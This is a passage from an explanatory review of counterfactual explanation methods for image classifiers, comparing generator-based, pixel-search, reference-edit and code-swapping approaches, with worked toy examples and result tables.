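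$$x_{j+1} = x_j + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\nabla f_y(x_j) + \varepsilon r_j$$

where f_y is the logit of the target class, ε is a small step size and r_j is random noise. The gradient raises the logit and the noise keeps the images varied. After many small steps, the images approximately follow a density proportional to e^(f_y(x)), so images with high logits are the most common. The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual is its average distance to a set of these samples. Its implausibility is its average distance to real training images of the target class.

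The researchers' own method, ECCCo, searches the input directly, without a generator. It penalises low logits for the target class, uncertain predictions and distance from the original. The table compares it with REVISE and the plain search on MNIST and on tabular data about Californian house prices. A joint energy model is a classifier that has also learned to generate data. Each cell gives unfaithfulness, then implausibility. Both are distances, where lower is better, and they are comparable only within a row.

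| Classifier | ECCCo | REVISE | Plain search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 0.243 / 0.420 | 0.248 / 0.301 | 0.247 / 0.344 |
| House prices, ordinary networks | 3.69 / 1.94 | 3.96 / 0.58 | 4.04 / 1.13 |
| House prices, joint energy models | 1.40 / 0.69 | 1.39 / 0.59 | 1.71 / 0.99 |

REVISE produced the most plausible explanations of the three methods for every classifier. Its explanations were less faithful than ECCCo's on the ordinary house-price networks and equally faithful on the joint energy models, so using a generator doesn't necessarily make explanations unfaithful. Plausibility and faithfulness conflict when what the classifier has learned about a class differs from the data. The evidence for images is weak because the unfaithfulness scores on MNIST differ by only about 2%.

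These scores also favour ECCCo because it raises the same logit used to generate the comparison samples. Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the measure needs gradients, so it cannot assess classifiers such as decision trees. More fundamentally, a classifier's predictions do not determine the samples. Adding the same function c(x) to all ten logits of a digit classifier leaves every probability unchanged but multiplies the sampling density by e^(c(x)). If c(x) is very high near the training images and low elsewhere, the samples will look like digits, even though the classifier labels every image as before.

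The measure can also count an accident of training as something the classifier has learned. For the three-pixel classifier f(x) = x₁ + 4x₂ + 20x₃, with each pixel limited to values between −1 and 1, sampling in proportion to e^(f(x)) gives an average image of about (0.31, 0.75, 0.95). Every real image has x₃ = 0, so a counterfactual that resembles these samples must be unrealistic. Yet the weight of 20 may be left over from random initialisation. A counterfactual that is faithful by this measure correctly shows how the classifier scores images, but not necessarily what it learned from the data.

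### Does an explanation have to be realistic?

The argument for restricting explanations to the data manifold is that people want to know how a classifier behaves on the kind of inputs it receives. The owner of a diagnostic classifier for X-rays, for example, wants to know how it responds to X-rays. Anders and colleagues argue that a classifier's behaviour off the manifold is largely arbitrary. On these premises, an explanation that leaves the manifold describes irrelevant behaviour.

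The premise about how the classifier is used holds only while the images it receives resemble the training data. Even then, the premise supports restricting explanations to the data manifold, but not to the images a particular generator can produce. It also doesn't justify excluding every change that people can't see, because Ilyas and colleagues found predictive patterns of this kind in real photographs.

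Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue against using a generator because it explains one black box with another. If a counterfactual shows a larger tumour, the cause could be the classifier's boundary, the generator's biases or an artifact of the search. They add that an audit does not need realistic images, since it should find cases where a small, medically meaningless change makes the classifier predict disease.

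Researchers cannot separate the classifier's influence from the generator's using a single sequence, but they can do so to some extent by comparing sequences. Joshi and colleagues, for example, tested two hair-colour classifiers with the same generator. A researcher can also keep the classifier fixed and change the generator. Cues that appear with several very different generators are less likely to come from any one of them, though all the generators may omit the same cue.

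A pixel search uses no generator, but its result still depends on a choice outside the classifier, which is how to measure distance. Different measures give different nearest crossings of the decision boundary. The table shows this for the three-pixel classifier, with each search starting from (1, 0.5, 0).

| Distance to minimise | Nearest crossing | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute changes | (1, 0.5, −0.15) | Only x₃ |
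| Ordinary straight-line distance | (0.993, 0.471, −0.144) | Mostly x₃ |
| Largest change to any pixel | (0.88, 0.38, −0.12) | All three equally |

All three answers about the same boundary are correct, but someone who saw only the last might think the classifier gives the three pixels equal weight. In an audit, finding a small change that fools a particular classifier reveals little about it, because most ordinary networks can be fooled this way. The size of the change and where it has to be are more useful.

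Researchers have had a similar argument about feature attribution, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines two ways of calculating Shapley values, a standard form of attribution. Both measure how the prediction changes as inputs become known. The interventional version draws values for the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, which can produce combinations that never occur, while the observational version draws only values that fit the known inputs.

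Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, and both average zero. For the input (1, 1), the interventional version gives x₁ a credit of 1 and x₂ a credit of 0, which correctly describes the model's calculation. The observational version gives each 0.5 because knowing x₂ is as good as knowing x₁, which correctly describes which inputs carry the information. Chen and colleagues concluded that the choice depends on the application. They favoured staying true to the model for credit risk, since an applicant needs to know what would change the model's output, and staying true to the data for biological discovery.

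An explanation restricted to a generator's images has the same weakness as the observational version. If the generator always changes x₁ and x₂ together, its images may suggest that the model uses x₂ even if it uses only x₁. An explanation without a generator can change them separately, but only by giving the model inputs that do not occur. When two properties never vary separately in the data, no explanation can both use realistic inputs and test each property separately.

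### Compromises between the two

Some methods make unrealistic images less likely without ruling them out. He and Gori (2026) write in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* that diffusion-based methods typically use the classifier to steer image generation towards the target class and penalise differences from the original image.

A simplified calculation shows what such a soft restriction does. Let the cost of changing pixel i by δᵢ be δᵢ²/sᵢ, where sᵢ is that pixel's variance in the data, and look for the cheapest change that flips a linear classifier with weights wᵢ. The share of the logit's change that comes from pixel i is

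$$\frac{s_i w_i^2}{\sum_j s_j w_j^2}$$

In the three-pixel example, suppose shape and texture each have a variance of 1. If x₃ has a standard deviation of 0.01, it contributes 0.2% of the change in the logit. If its standard deviation is 0.1, it contributes 19%, even though it changes by only 0.029. A soft restriction can therefore let a faint pattern contribute substantially to the flip if the classifier is sensitive enough to it. Such a method is more faithful than one that excludes the pattern, but a viewer may still attribute the whole flip to the visible changes.

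A classifier trained to resist adversarial changes can also guide the search, without any generator. The researcher follows this robust classifier's gradient until the classifier under study flips. If the robust classifier computes x₁ + 4x₂, the search from (1, 0.5, 0) ends at (0.824, −0.206, 0), the nearest boundary crossing on the data manifold. But robust training discourages the use of faint patterns, and it may discourage the use of fine texture as well. If the robust classifier computes only x₁, the search changes only shape and ends at (−2, 0.5, 0), so it does not reveal the studied classifier's use of texture, just as a search with a generator that cannot draw texture would not.

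*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) keeps the generator but adds numerical measurements of what changed. It treats the search for a counterfactual as an adversarial attack on the image's latent code, then uses a separate set of image descriptions to measure which named properties changed. Combining these measurements over many images could reveal, for example, that a search for blond hair also changes apparent gender. The method is still limited to images the generator can produce, and it can measure only properties for which someone has supplied descriptions.

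### Counterfactuals without a generator

Kelly and colleagues avoid both generators and robust guides by taking material from real images. Their method explains why a classifier labels a medical image healthy by finding a small edit that makes it report disease:

1. For each training image that the classifier labels diseased, find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for that label when the rest of the image is masked. The stronger version also requires that masking those pixels removes the label.
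2. Given a healthy-looking image, find the diseased training image closest to it in pixel distance.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image where the important pixels were in the diseased one.
4. Move the pixel values in the rectangle gradually towards those of the important pixels until the prediction flips, using a larger rectangle if necessary.
5. Smooth the outline of the changed area.

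The test used 560 brain scan slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative. An edit counted as a success if it flipped the prediction and stayed within a given distance of the original. The stronger version of the new method succeeded on 85% of the brain scans with an LPIPS limit of 0.25, and on 67% of the skin photographs with a limit of 0.48. A GAN-based method also flipped most of the brain scans, but none of its images stayed within the largest pixel distance allowed. On skin photographs, the GAN and a diffusion method overtook the new method when larger changes were allowed.

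The success measure favours a method that searches for small edits. The comparison still supports the concern about generators, because the GAN's images were much more alike than the photographs it started from. Kelly and colleagues infer that the GAN had learned to apply nearly the same transformation to every image. They suggest that shortcuts in the classifier may have made this worse, so it is hard to separate the GAN's contribution from the classifier's.

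Kelly and colleagues' method is also restricted, because each edit must fit in a rectangle whose position and pixel values come from another patient's scan. If no edit changes the classifier's decision, the boundary may still be close in a direction the method does not try. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a varied set of reference images, and they have not yet tested whether clinicians find the edits useful. When the classifier misses a real tumour, though, such an edit can show how little extra evidence the classifier would have needed to detect it.

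### Counterfactuals without a classifier

He and Gori leave the classifier out of the search for counterfactuals. When a classifier guides the search, its shortcuts and errors affect the counterfactual, so the changes may not match the real difference between healthy and diseased patients. Their method takes two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours, and uses an encoder to convert each image into a StyleGAN2 code. Another network splits the code into a part c common to both sets and a part s specific to one set. Generating an image from the c of a healthy scan and the s of a tumour scan adds a tumour while keeping the patient's anatomy.

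Training has to ensure that c contains no information about the class. One additional network learns to identify from c which set an image came from, others learn to predict s from c, and the splitting network learns to make them all fail. The separation was good but incomplete. A simple classifier could identify tumour scans with 95% accuracy from s and 58% from c, where 50% would be ideal. When the researchers swapped s between brain scans, a separate image classifier assigned 93.9% of the results to the intended class. Refining the fine detail made the images more realistic but lowered this figure to 91.4%.

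An explanation used to audit a classifier should reveal the classifier's bias, but He and Gori present these images as explanations that are less sensitive to it. Two classifiers that respond to texture in opposite ways would get the same counterfactual. The pictures show how the two sets of images differ, which may include shortcuts in the data. If one hospital supplied all the tumour scans and another all the healthy ones, s could contain the difference between their scanners.

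Running a classifier on such images does reveal something about it. If adding a tumour does not change the prediction, the classifier has missed something that matters. The classifier had no part in making the images, so they were not optimised to include hidden changes that fool it. However, the test covers only the differences that the method found between the two sets, so it can miss an unusual cue that one classifier has picked up.

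The methods in this dispute are therefore useful for different questions.

| Method | What shapes the result | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | Classifier and distance measure | How small a change is enough to flip the prediction? |
| Latent traversal or search | Classifier and generator | Which changes that this generator can make will flip it? |
| Latent attack with one generator per class | Classifier and generators | Which realistic variations of an image does the classifier get wrong? |
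| ECCCo | Classifier's logits and distance measure | What does a high-scoring image of the target class look like? |
| Edits taken from other scans | Classifier and reference images | Which small local edit makes the classifier report disease? |
| Swapping class-specific codes | Two sets of images and a generator | How do the two classes differ in the data? |
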